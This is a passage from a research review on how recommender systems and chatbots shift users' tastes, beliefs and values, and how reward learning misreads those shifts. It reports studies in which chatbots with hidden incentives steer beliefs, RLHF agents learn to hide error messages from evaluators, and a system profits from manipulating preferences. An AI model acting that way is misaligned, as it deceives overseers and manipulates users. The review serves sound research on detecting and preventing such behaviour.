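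Sguerra and colleagues object that the exposure rule of Curmei and colleagues moves a user's whole taste towards an item, although a person can discover The Rolling Stones without liking The Beatles any less. In their own model, repetition changes only the distance between the user and one song:

distance now = starting distance − λ × (recent plays)

Each play counts less as time passes, so the distance grows back when the user takes a break, and it can never fall below zero. Interest is a quadratic function of distance, such as 6d − d², where d is the distance. A strange song might start at a distance of 5, where interest is 5. Repetition brings the distance down to 3, where interest peaks at 9, and then to 1, where interest is back to 5. A song that starts at 3 because the listener already knows the style can only become less interesting with repetition, which would explain the pattern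 for classic rock.

The researchers tested whether the model could predict if a user would listen to a song at each encounter, using user-song pairs left out of training. Its accuracy was 64.3 per cent, with listens and skips weighted equally, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The best alternative, assuming that the user would do the same as last time, scored 59.9 per cent. The curve therefore adds some information, but most of what decides whether someone finishes a song remains unexplained. The comparison did not include the three rules of Curmei and colleagues, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from the inverted U.

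*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models each user with a fixed inherent profile and a current profile that moves towards each item they consume, at a rate that can differ between items. This is similar to combining exposure with a baseline. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) uses records from MovieLens, a film-rating site, and the music service Last.fm to study how users fare as recommendations become more novel. This could help to show when people have had enough novelty, which is a different effect from boredom with repetition.

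Other researchers simulate users with language models. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users saw a feed that recommended only action and horror films. They began to rate films in these categories higher, particularly after more than 20 pages, and tended to rate very different categories lower. The paper calls for further validation. A language model may also have learned from its training text that people like what is familiar, in which case the simulation would repeat the theory instead of testing it.

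*PsyBer-Agent* (2026) is closer to real behaviour because its model was trained on Amazon customers' records for magazine subscriptions. In a simulation of 10,000 users, the psychological factors driving their behaviour gradually weakened as they kept browsing, and the most popular magazines were broadly the same as in the real data. But users whose tastes never changed could produce the same bestsellers. A stronger test would be to show real people randomly chosen items different numbers of times, then measure weeks later how much they like those items, similar ones and the things they liked before.

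## When is a changed preference really a changed belief?

People can stop choosing something they like as much as ever because they have learned something about it, whereas exposure and boredom are thought to change the liking itself. For example, a diner who orders oysters every Friday might read that the local oysters are unsafe and order pasta from then on. The diner's basic preferences, which rank outcomes such as a good meal or a night of illness, may not have changed. Preferring to order pasta is a derived preference, which follows from the basic ones and a belief about the risk.

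Expected-utility theory weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Let u be the diner's enjoyment of safe oysters and q the chance of illness that the diner believes in. If illness is worth −90, ordering oysters has an expected value of

(1 − q)u − 90q

Pasta is always worth 6.

| | Enjoyment, u | Believed risk, q | Expected value of oysters | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the article | 10 | 1% | 9 | Oysters |
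| After, if only the belief changed | 10 | 10% | 0 | Pasta |
| After, if only the taste changed | 0.9 | 1% | about 0 | Pasta |

In the last two rows, the diner would place the same order and give the same rating of how appealing the oysters sound, so neither reveals whether taste or belief changed. A mixture of the two would also fit, such as an enjoyment of 5 and a believed risk of 5.3 per cent. Or the article may have changed neither and only made health more salient. A change in taste and a change in belief lead to different choices only when something else changes, such as the restaurant being able to guarantee safe oysters. The diner whose belief had changed would then value them at 10 and order them again, while the diner whose taste had changed would stay with pasta.

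### How errors enter the learned reward

Reward-learning systems usually assume that people choose well apart from random errors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common version, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), much as it was for the simulated feed users. If β is 0.5, a diner who fears a 10 per cent risk prefers pasta by 6 points and orders it about 95 per cent of the time. Suppose the true risk is 1 per cent and the system assumes that the diner knows this. It can then explain the orders only if u is about 0.9, so it wrongly infers that the diner dislikes oysters. More Fridays of data would make it more confident in this mistaken estimate. An assistant that relied on the estimate would keep ordering pasta even after the oysters became perfectly safe.

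Changing β does not solve the problem, because β allows for random errors and this error is always in the same direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list other systematic errors, including misjudged probabilities and sensitivity to how a choice is worded. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) notes that reward learning still typically assumes an optimal or noisily optimal teacher, although some newer methods look for places where the teaching was unreliable.

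Moods can enter the learned reward in the same way, and Carroll and colleagues do not separate moods from tastes or beliefs in their cognitive state θ. So a designer who sees only that the reward for oysters has fallen to 0 cannot tell which diner would welcome better information.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A system might try to learn people's errors and their preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it cannot separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function,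 so the observer cannot rule out any reward function.

Three absurd descriptions fit the diner perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and does whatever the diner does | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the diner does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the diner does, 0 for anything else |

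More data cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and showed that the absurd descriptions are close to the simplest possible. They also argued that sensible descriptions are longer, because they have to specify details such as why irrelevant numbers distort people's valuations of chocolate more than of wine. This second claim is a conjecture, but the problem remains without it, because reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner pursue the opposite of its input produces the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

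Asking the diner does not avoid the problem by itself, because an answer is also behaviour, and we have to assume that people usually answer sincerely. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable aim or a mistake, and we cannot derive them from observation alone. People agree fairly well about each other's aims, so they must already share many of these assumptions.

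Their example is a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want to win money, and judge from the cards that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has a stronger one. These aims are opposites, but each comes with a belief that makes calling sensible. Watching what she does when she knows his cards would help us tell which aim she has, provided we assume that people pursue their aims competently once they know the facts.

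With that assumption, guaranteeing that the oysters are safe becomes a useful test of the diner's taste. It also helps to assume that one news article is more likely to change someone's beliefs than their tastes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general assumption called resource rationality, which holds that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. A system could then give more weight to choices people had thought about for longer. This is a promising way to handle hasty mistakes, but it is less useful in the diner's case, because the diner may have thought carefully about a false report. Armstrong and Mindermann considered related ideas and expected them to be extremely difficult to apply.

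The ambiguity also affects how a system interprets its own influence. When a customer buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, the customer may now want the product, or the advertisement may have overridden what the customer wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system can gain from overriding someone even when it thinks the new preferences are probably not genuine. Suppose leaving the person alone is worth 10, while manipulating them is worth 100 by their apparent new preferences and 6 by their original ones. If the system gives the new preferences a 5 per cent chance of being genuine, manipulation has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7, so the system manipulates the person because this is more than 10.

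### Beliefs that people want to hold

Wants can also shape beliefs. The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled this in 1982, using the theory of cognitive dissonance. FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), an article from a free-market foundation, describes their example, in which higher wages attract workers to hazardous jobs. Once in the job, workers would rather not feel afraid, and believing that the job is safe removes the fear. But workers who believe this have no reason to buy safety equipment when it becomes available.

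Suppose an accident would cost a worker 1,000 and has a 2 per cent chance of happening. Equipment that prevents it will go on sale later for 8. A worker who acknowledges the danger suffers 15 units of fear in the meantime and then buys the equipment, for a total loss of 23. A worker who denies the danger feels no fear, buys nothing and has an expected loss of 20. Denial is therefore better for the worker, even though it means refusing equipment worth far more than its price. If the fear were only 10 units, acknowledging the danger would be better.

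A reward learner that assumed the worker was well informed would misread this refusal. Because the worker turned down protection from a 2 per cent risk at a price of 8, the learner would infer that the worker puts the cost of an accident below 400. The worker actually puts it at 1,000, and denies the risk partly because accidents are so frightening.

Econlib summarises the model as one in which fully rational people deliberately choose irrational beliefs. Few people could simply decide to believe that a mine is safe. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) review less deliberate ways to reach such beliefs. People can avoid information, discount bad news or treat their own conduct as evidence, as when someone attempts a dangerous physical challenge to prove that they are healthy. These beliefs can be valuable in themselves, because hope feels better than dread and confidence helps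 people persevere.

There is good evidence for some of this. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, refuse a free and accurate test. In experiments where people received feedback on their intelligence or attractiveness, they adjusted their beliefs by about the right amount after good news but too little after bad news. A person who merely made mistakes would not favour good news so consistently.

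Bénabou and Tirole give two more signs that a belief is motivated rather than just mistaken. Education and analytical skill do not reliably protect people against motivated beliefs, and sometimes make them better at explaining evidence away. Challenging a motivated belief also tends to provoke anger, whereas someone who was just mistaken should welcome the correction.

Other models explicitly link beliefs to payoffs. In *Priors and Desires*, an optimist who decides to have a picnic becomes more confident of good weather, but one who stays at home does not. In a model by Kovach (2015), people give too much weight to the possibilities in which their past choices turn out well. If these models are right, a researcher cannot recover someone's tastes by measuring their beliefs and subtracting the effect of those beliefs on their choices. A smoker may report a low risk of cancer because they enjoy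 smoking, in which case the taste has already affected the measured belief.

### What a conversation with a chatbot does to beliefs

An AI system that advises people can change their beliefs directly. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured this with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. They call their framework and dataset PUPPET. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement on a slider from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk. Participants rated the statement again after 5 to 10 exchanges with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o.

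The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions. In four, the chatbot had a hidden incentive that was either harmful (such as selling something) or prosocial, and its advice was either generic or tailored to the participant's profile. In the other two, it had no hidden incentive.

Ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence because it includes the conditions with no hidden incentive, as well as the ordinary imprecision of using a slider twice. Upward and downward movements largely cancelled out, leaving a small standardised effect of about 0.15. The better evidence of manipulation is that a harmful incentive doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief. Doubling the odds would raise a 35 per cent chance, for example, to about 52 per cent.

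Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each person's second rating from the first rating and the conversation. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.38 to 0.46. This is well above chance, but it was of little practical use for predicting individuals:

| Model, without the participant's profile | Correlation with actual shift | Average error, in points |
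|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |

Predicting that nobody would change their mind would have given an average error of 15.7 points, the same as the average shift. The best model improved on this error by less than 1.5 points, and two models did slightly worse than predicting no change. Adding each participant's demographics and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions. These models are well behind the current best, so newer ones may predict better.

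Existing tools for detecting manipulative language did even worse. Their scores were almost unrelated to how far people's views moved, except for a general persuasiveness rating, which had a correlation of only 0.14. A developer who checked transcripts for manipulative tactics would therefore learn little about which users had changed their minds.

PUPPET measured stated beliefs right after the conversation, so it does not show whether they lasted or affected behavior. Some of its statements also mix fact with value. Someone who comes to agree that overworking can improve life outcomes may have changed their prediction of what overworking leads to, or their idea of a good life. At the end, the researchers told participants about the hidden incentive and asked whether it was morally wrong, but did not ask them to rate the original statement again. A third rating could have shown how much of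 the shift remained once people knew why the chatbot had given its advice.

### Approval from people who see only part of the work

A system can also earn approval through people's false beliefs without changing their tastes. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study RLHF when the person giving feedback cannot see everything the AI did. They assume the person's preferences stay fixed, and that the person forms a belief about what happened and judges the expected value given that belief. Standard RLHF treats this as a judgment of what really happened.

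One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. A user who sees a log with no message about the installation cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. A user who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure would value such a log at −0.6.

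| What the agent does | True expected value | Value the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on this feedback teaches the agent to hide errors. In this example, hiding errors benefits the agent unless the user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above five-sixths. The benefit comes within a single task, so the agent doesn't need to plan far ahead.

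Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent gains approval by making people overestimate its work. Too much suspicion can cause a different problem, which they call overjustification. If a successful installation normally produces no message, a suspicious user may assume that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to prove that it did the work by producing long logs that the user would rather not read. Suppose that the same events always produce the same observations, and that a policy is best by the user's feedback but not by the user's true preferences. Lang and colleagues prove that this policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is truly best but does not maximise feedback.

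They propose modelling what the user believed. In four tests with simulated users, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that modelled beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not contain enough information to guarantee success.

Even an exact model of the user's beliefs may not remove this shortage of information. Suppose a user who sees no message thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried, and values the log at −3. A hidden failure and no attempt could be worth −6 and 0, or 4 and −10, because both pairs average −3. With the second pair, hiding a failure would be desirable. Feedback about logs with no message gives the designer only the average, so the designer also needs either an extra assumption or some feedback from people who know which event occurred.

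Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the approach more realistic. People rarely assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, so the new model describes their beliefs by a few features. In an earlier experiment, people watching a simulated robot hand on video sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it. A system that knew this could credit their approval to grasping. If r is the value of a feature, then

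true value = sum of (how far each feature is present × r)

feedback = sum of (how far the person believes each feature is present × r)

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if evaluators' beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. If evaluators always believed that a hand near the ball was also grasping it, their feedback could not show which of the two they valued. The proposal is theoretical, and nobody can yet list the features that real evaluators use. Lang and Forré suggest extracting them from the internal representations of large AI models.

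### Why the difference matters for judging influence

A belief about the world can be compared with the facts. If the true risk from oysters is 1 per cent but the diner believes it is 10 per cent, the diner gives up oysters worth 9 for pasta worth 6, losing 3 by their own tastes. Correcting the belief would help the diner without anyone deciding which tastes are better. If the diner's taste has changed instead, pasta is better by the new taste but worse by the old one, and measuring the risk from oysters can't settle which taste should count.

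Distinguishing tastes from beliefs could help to separate Bob the conspiracy theorist from Diana, who came to welcome nudges to exercise, even though they give the same ratings. If θ recorded tastes and beliefs separately, a designer could ask how each person would rate events if they kept their tastes but had accurate beliefs. Bob would probably lose his enthusiasm if it depended on thinking the conspiracies were true. Diana might keep hers, because her change came from feeling more or less energetic. But if Bob simply enjoyed conspiracy theories as entertainment, accurate beliefs would not change his rating, and the designer would again have to choose between his earlier and later selves.

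Under this standard, someone also has to decide what is true, which is risky if the same AI system advises the user and judges the user's beliefs. And correcting a belief can hurt. A person who has declined a test for Huntington's disease may reasonably want to remain uncertain, so a system does not have permission to supply a correct answer just because one exists.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also question whether basic tastes and factual beliefs explain every preference. They argue that people construct many preferences from reasons and from values such as health, honesty or beauty. Someone might stop eating oysters after deciding that it is cruel, even if they like the taste as much as before and consider oysters just as safe. Other people can still offer reasons for or against this change, so some changed preferences are open to criticism even though no measurement could prove them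 wrong.

### Tests that could tell them apart

A researcher can separate the two explanations of the diner's switch by changing one thing at a time:

| Test | If only the belief changed | If only the taste changed |
|---|---|---|
| Give good evidence that the oysters are safe | The diner orders oysters again | The diner keeps ordering pasta |
| Pay the diner for an accurate estimate of the risk | The estimate is higher than before | The estimate is the same |
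| Offer oysters that the diner knows come from safe water elsewhere | The diner enjoys them as before | The diner enjoys them less |
| Offer a different shellfish from the suspect water | The diner avoids it too | The diner avoids it only if it tastes similar |

The first test is the most direct, but a return to oysters is more informative than a continued refusal. If the diner orders oysters again, the old taste has probably survived. If not, the diner may dislike oysters, distrust the new evidence or have formed a habit of ordering pasta. Correction may also fail when someone is motivated to keep a belief, like a worker who would rather not think about danger. Measuring the believed risk after the correction helps, because a diner who accepts that the oysters are safe and still refuses them probably has some reason other than fear of illness.

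Researchers should also give the correction to only a random half of the people who switched. Some diners would have returned to oysters anyway as they forgot the article, and without a comparison group researchers would wrongly attribute their return to the correction. The correction should come soon after the switch, before a habit forms.

AI systems could sometimes correct a person's mistaken beliefs while learning from them, instead of inferring preferences from feedback based on those beliefs. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes robots that tell a human teacher what they have and have not understood. In an earlier human study it cites, people taught more informatively when the robot chose these statements using a model of the teacher's possible biases. This approach covers only mistaken beliefs about the robot, and it assumes the robot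 reports its own knowledge honestly.

For RLHF, developers could show some evaluators the full record of what the AI did and ask them to rate the work again. If their approval of the installation agent falls once they see the hidden errors, the first rating depended on a false belief. Full reviews are expensive, but Lang and colleagues point to work on combining a few of them with many cheaper, partial reviews. The comparison works only if evaluators can understand the full record, which becomes less likely as the AI's work becomes more complex.

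## What shifts in taste and values have been measured in users of AI systems?

People who watched a type of video yesterday are more likely to watch it today. Watching may have given them a taste for it, or they may have liked it all along. Economists call the first explanation state dependence and the second heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between people. Records of ordinary use are often consistent with both explanations.

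Suppose half of an app's users are fans of cookery videos and watch one on 80 per cent of days, while the other half watch one on 20 per cent of days. Nobody's taste ever changes. Most of those who watched yesterday are fans, so 68 per cent of them watch again today, compared with 32 per cent of those who skipped yesterday. Now suppose instead that all users start out identical, and that watching raises anyone's chance of watching the next day to 68 per cent while skipping lowers it to 32 per cent. The two apps produce the same figures for any two consecutive days, and only a longer record begins to separate them:

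| Previous two days | Chance of watching today if tastes are fixed | Chance if yesterday's viewing changes people |
|---|---|---|
| Watched, watched | 76% | 68% |
| Watched, skipped | 50% | 32% |
| Skipped, watched | 50% | 68% |
| Skipped, skipped | 24% | 32% |

If tastes are fixed, the order of the two days doesn't matter. But a passing mood or a free week would also make yesterday more informative than the day before, so even long records leave doubt about whether tastes have changed.

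Experiments can better isolate the effect of watching. If the app picks at random who watches on the first day, both groups contain the same mix of fans. With fixed tastes, half of each group then watches on the second day, so any gap between the groups is an effect of watching. Measuring the same people repeatedly shows how much their answers vary anyway. A washout, a period without the treatment before the last measurement, shows whether the change outlasts the experience. The system must treat everyone alike during the washout, because otherwise a lasting difference may come from the system rather than the person.

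### How much answers vary anyway

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people change their answers to moral questions when no AI system is trying to influence them. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as number of dependent children and years on the waiting list. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of these came up twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three valid sessions over up to two weeks.

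On average, these people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. Someone who does so at random 10 per cent of the time will give different answers on two occasions 18 per cent of the time. Researchers who run a before-and-after study of a chatbot without a control group could mistake all of this random variation for the chatbot's influence.

People were least consistent when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced. Boltzmann rationality predicts this, because it treats choices as more random when the options are close in value. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Constant random error would not produce this decline, so it doesn't explain all of the inconsistency.

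They then split the participants at the median on both kinds of stability:

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer facts |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer facts |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept changing how much each fact mattered |

The result for the last group calls for caution because the measure of change adds up the differences between successive sessions. It can only rise, and noisy answers alone would make it rise quickly. Prediction errors are better evidence. When the researchers trained neural networks on one session's answers from this group, the errors grew with time in three of four tests. Constant noise would have made the networks equally inaccurate throughout, although growing fatigue could also explain the growing errors.

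Instability also made people harder to model. One common method had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. When GPT-2, an older language model, was trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but its predictions were less accurate for every group.

People who came to rely on fewer facts may have grown tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues suggest that a system should probably ignore the first kind of change and follow the second. The choices look the same in both cases, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

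### A shift that faded within one task

A chatbot can shift the values people report even when it is instructed not to take sides. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas. In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then rated from 1 to 6 how closely they resembled the people in 19 short descriptions. The main score was the average rating for personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the average for social values, such as tradition and concern for others.

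Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots were instructed to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations in the same interface but could not reply. Comparing the two groups measures the effect of conversation beyond that of reading AI text.

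Compared with the control group, people moved towards personal values by 0.43 points after talking to ChatGPT, 0.38 after Claude and 0.31 after Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). They mainly gave higher ratings to self-enhancement values, such as achievement and power, and reported caring about others nearly as much as before. By the end of the third dilemma and its questionnaire, which took about six minutes, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 and were no longer statistically significant.

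Conversations took 3.7 minutes longer than reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the shift. The researchers did not score which side the advice favoured, so the study shows a change in stated values but not whether that change affected anyone's advice.

A model with a slowly decaying habit stock would not predict such a quick return. Dietrich and List's theory fits better, because a conversation can make some considerations salient without changing the underlying ranking. A shift lasting a few minutes could still matter if the person makes a decision in that time. It could also mislead an assistant that asks about a user's values at the end of a chat and then relies on the answers for months.

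The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted with a chatbot for five minutes. When the chatbot was instructed to shift their moral judgements, those judgements changed for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

### Ratings, beliefs and films

Recommender systems were influencing the ratings they learn from well before chatbots became common. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on how seeing a predicted rating affects the rating a person then gives. In the first two, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. Ratings moved towards the prediction, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

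Suppose a viewer who would have given a programme 3 stars sees a prediction of 4.5 and gives it 3.5. The system records an error of 1 star instead of 1.5, so its influence on the rating makes it look more accurate. It also learns a stronger preference for such programmes than the viewer would have reported without seeing the prediction. The viewer may have enjoyed the programme more, or may have used the prediction as a guide to what the stars mean. A rating given minutes after viewing does not show which explanation is right or whether the viewer's taste has changed lastingly. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), a later paper by the same researchers, treated the effect as a bias and studied whether different rating displays could reduce it.

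*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence about beliefs, from a field experiment on a film-recommendation site. It measured how recommendations changed what the same users watched. A recommendation can make users aware of a film, or give them reason to think they would probably like it. The second effect was stronger, particularly among less experienced users. This supports models in which a recommendation changes beliefs but not tastes, at least up to the moment of choice. Whether watching the film then changes the user's taste is a separate question.

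Evidence that recommenders broaden people's tastes is harder to interpret. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that nudging people to explore had a residual effect on their profiles. But a recommender builds a profile from past behaviour, so choices made under a nudge can change a user's profile even if their tastes stay the same.

### Switching a feed algorithm on and off

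Most large feed experiments measure political attitudes, which combine values with beliefs about facts. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones. This substantially changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

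In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo the effect of switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of these users had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
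|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Some political views shifted within weeks, but party loyalty did not, and neither did affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one. A model of a person that uses a single number for "political preference" could not represent this difference.

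The algorithm showed users more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, but fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative accounts. If they had then returned to a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than if they had never left. The list of followed accounts could therefore sustain an attitude even if it would fade without exposure. In a DR-MDP, that list is part of the outside state s and the attitude is part of the cognitive state θ.

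This explanation is plausible, but no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off during the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues compared two groups of users who had chosen different feeds beforehand, and adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits cannot rule out differences in unrecorded ones. The shift also seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved. Biased assimilation could explain why Republicans shifted, but it also predicts that Democrats would move further away from conservative posts. The sample was too small to test reliably whether the political groups responded differently.

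### A change in the system that looks like a change in the person

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign that had the opposite of its intended effect. For one week in 2022, a Chinese short-video platform boosted clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user after they received one such clip. The researchers compared 100,000 users assigned to the boost with 100,000 who were not.

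Night-time use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign, and was still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks later. The feed had also changed, so the lasting increase is not enough to show that the campaign created a habit. Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the boosted group's feed was almost 4 per cent higher than in the control group's, and the share of videos about books was 2.4 per cent lower. Luo and colleagues argue that the reminders revealed an interest in celebrities and related entertainment that the system had underestimated, and that the system then adjusted its recommendations.

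The evidence makes a purely personal change unlikely but doesn't exclude one. In almost every category, users also watched a larger share of the videos the feed offered. The system may have chosen better videos within each category, or users may have become more eager to watch. The influence could also run in both directions, since users who began staying up later would have given the system more late-night behaviour to learn from. To separate these explanations, the platform would have had to show both groups the same feed for a while after the campaign.

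### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

Recent experiments have also tested feeds that platforms do not currently offer. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. It compared five ranking methods with the platforms' own. One method favoured constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from varied sources.

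Together, the five methods reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Two methods, the one that demoted outrage and the one that added news, had significant effects on their own. The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

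People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Adding news produced one of the largest drops in polarization (0.044 standard deviations) and one of the clearest falls in reported experience (0.068). If people moved away from whatever disappointed them, as the conditioning rule of Curmei and colleagues assumes, unpopular content would be unlikely to soften their views. News knowledge did not improve, which also makes it harder to attribute the change to learning facts. Both inferences are tentative, because how people feel about a party differs from how much they like a post.

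Other experiments suggest that content does affect attitudes. Stray and colleagues report that Piccardi and colleagues narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points in ten days by demoting polarizing posts on X. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes an experiment that gave young American adults incentives to follow progressive video creators, which moved their policy attitudes to the left. A placebo group followed non-political creators, to help separate the effect of the content from the effect of more time on social media.

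*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that changing the feeds of a few thousand people, as many such experiments do, may not reveal what would happen if a platform changed everyone's. Users affect one another, so the outcome for one person depends on what other people's feeds contain. Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction from a platform-wide change, partly because creators would have a reason to post more constructive material, but their design could not test this.

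### The missing long-run evidence

Studies of these shifts have focused far more on politics than on everyday taste. No experiment appears to have changed people's music or video feeds for months, then given every group the same feed for a while before asking what they liked. Studies of conversations with AI, including the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, have lasted from minutes to weeks.

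The political experiments have a similar gap. Gauthier and colleagues and Stray and colleagues took their final surveys while participants still had their assigned feeds, so the results show what continuing exposure does but not what remains afterwards. This matters a great deal for prediction. Suppose that each week of exposure adds a fixed amount to an attitude, and that the total shift after seven weeks is 0.12 standard deviations, as on X. Very different rates of decay fit that one measurement:

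| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | If half the shift survives each week | If all of it survives |
|---|---|---|
| After 7 weeks of exposure | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| After a year of exposure | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| After 7 weeks of exposure and 2 without | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Under the first model, seven weeks produced nearly all the change the feed would ever cause, and that change disappears soon after the feed returns to normal. Under the second, the same feed would move people by almost a full standard deviation within a year. A survey two weeks after the experiment could have distinguished between the models, provided that participants had also unfollowed the accounts they found during it.

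## How does the choice of human model change the predicted manipulation?

Whether a system gains by inducing a taste also depends on whether the taste lasts. We can compare the human models by applying each to the same hypothetical system, which serves a user one of two kinds of content, A or B, in each period. The user rates A at 5 and, at first, B at 2. The system plans over H periods to maximise real-time reward, which is the sum of the ratings the user gives along the way.

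Serving A every time earns 5H. If tastes never change, serving B every time earns only 2H, so the only reason to serve B is its effect on the user. These numbers are illustrative, and the exact horizons mean little by themselves. But every model starts from the same two ratings, so differences between the results come from the models and the reward.

### The same choice under five models

Under habit formation, suppose the user rates B at 2 + 3S, where S is the habit stock. The stock starts at 0, then halves each period and gains 1 for each serving of B, so it is 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 at the first four servings. The user rates those servings 2, 5, 6.5 and 7.25. B's ratings total 13.5 over three periods, compared with 15 for A, but 20.75 over four periods, compared with 20 for A. A system that looks four or more periods ahead therefore builds the habit.

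Under mere exposure, suppose each serving of B closes 10 per cent of the gap between its rating and 8. At the nth serving the user rates B at 8 − 6 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, and the total over H periods is

8H − 60(1 − 0.9ᴴ)

This comes to 79.1 over 16 periods, compared with 80 for A, and 86.0 over 17 periods, compared with 85 for A. B's rating approaches 8 in the long run, as it does with the habit, but it rises so slowly that B's total exceeds A's only when H is at least 17. If each serving closed only 1 per cent of the gap, H would have to be at least 160.

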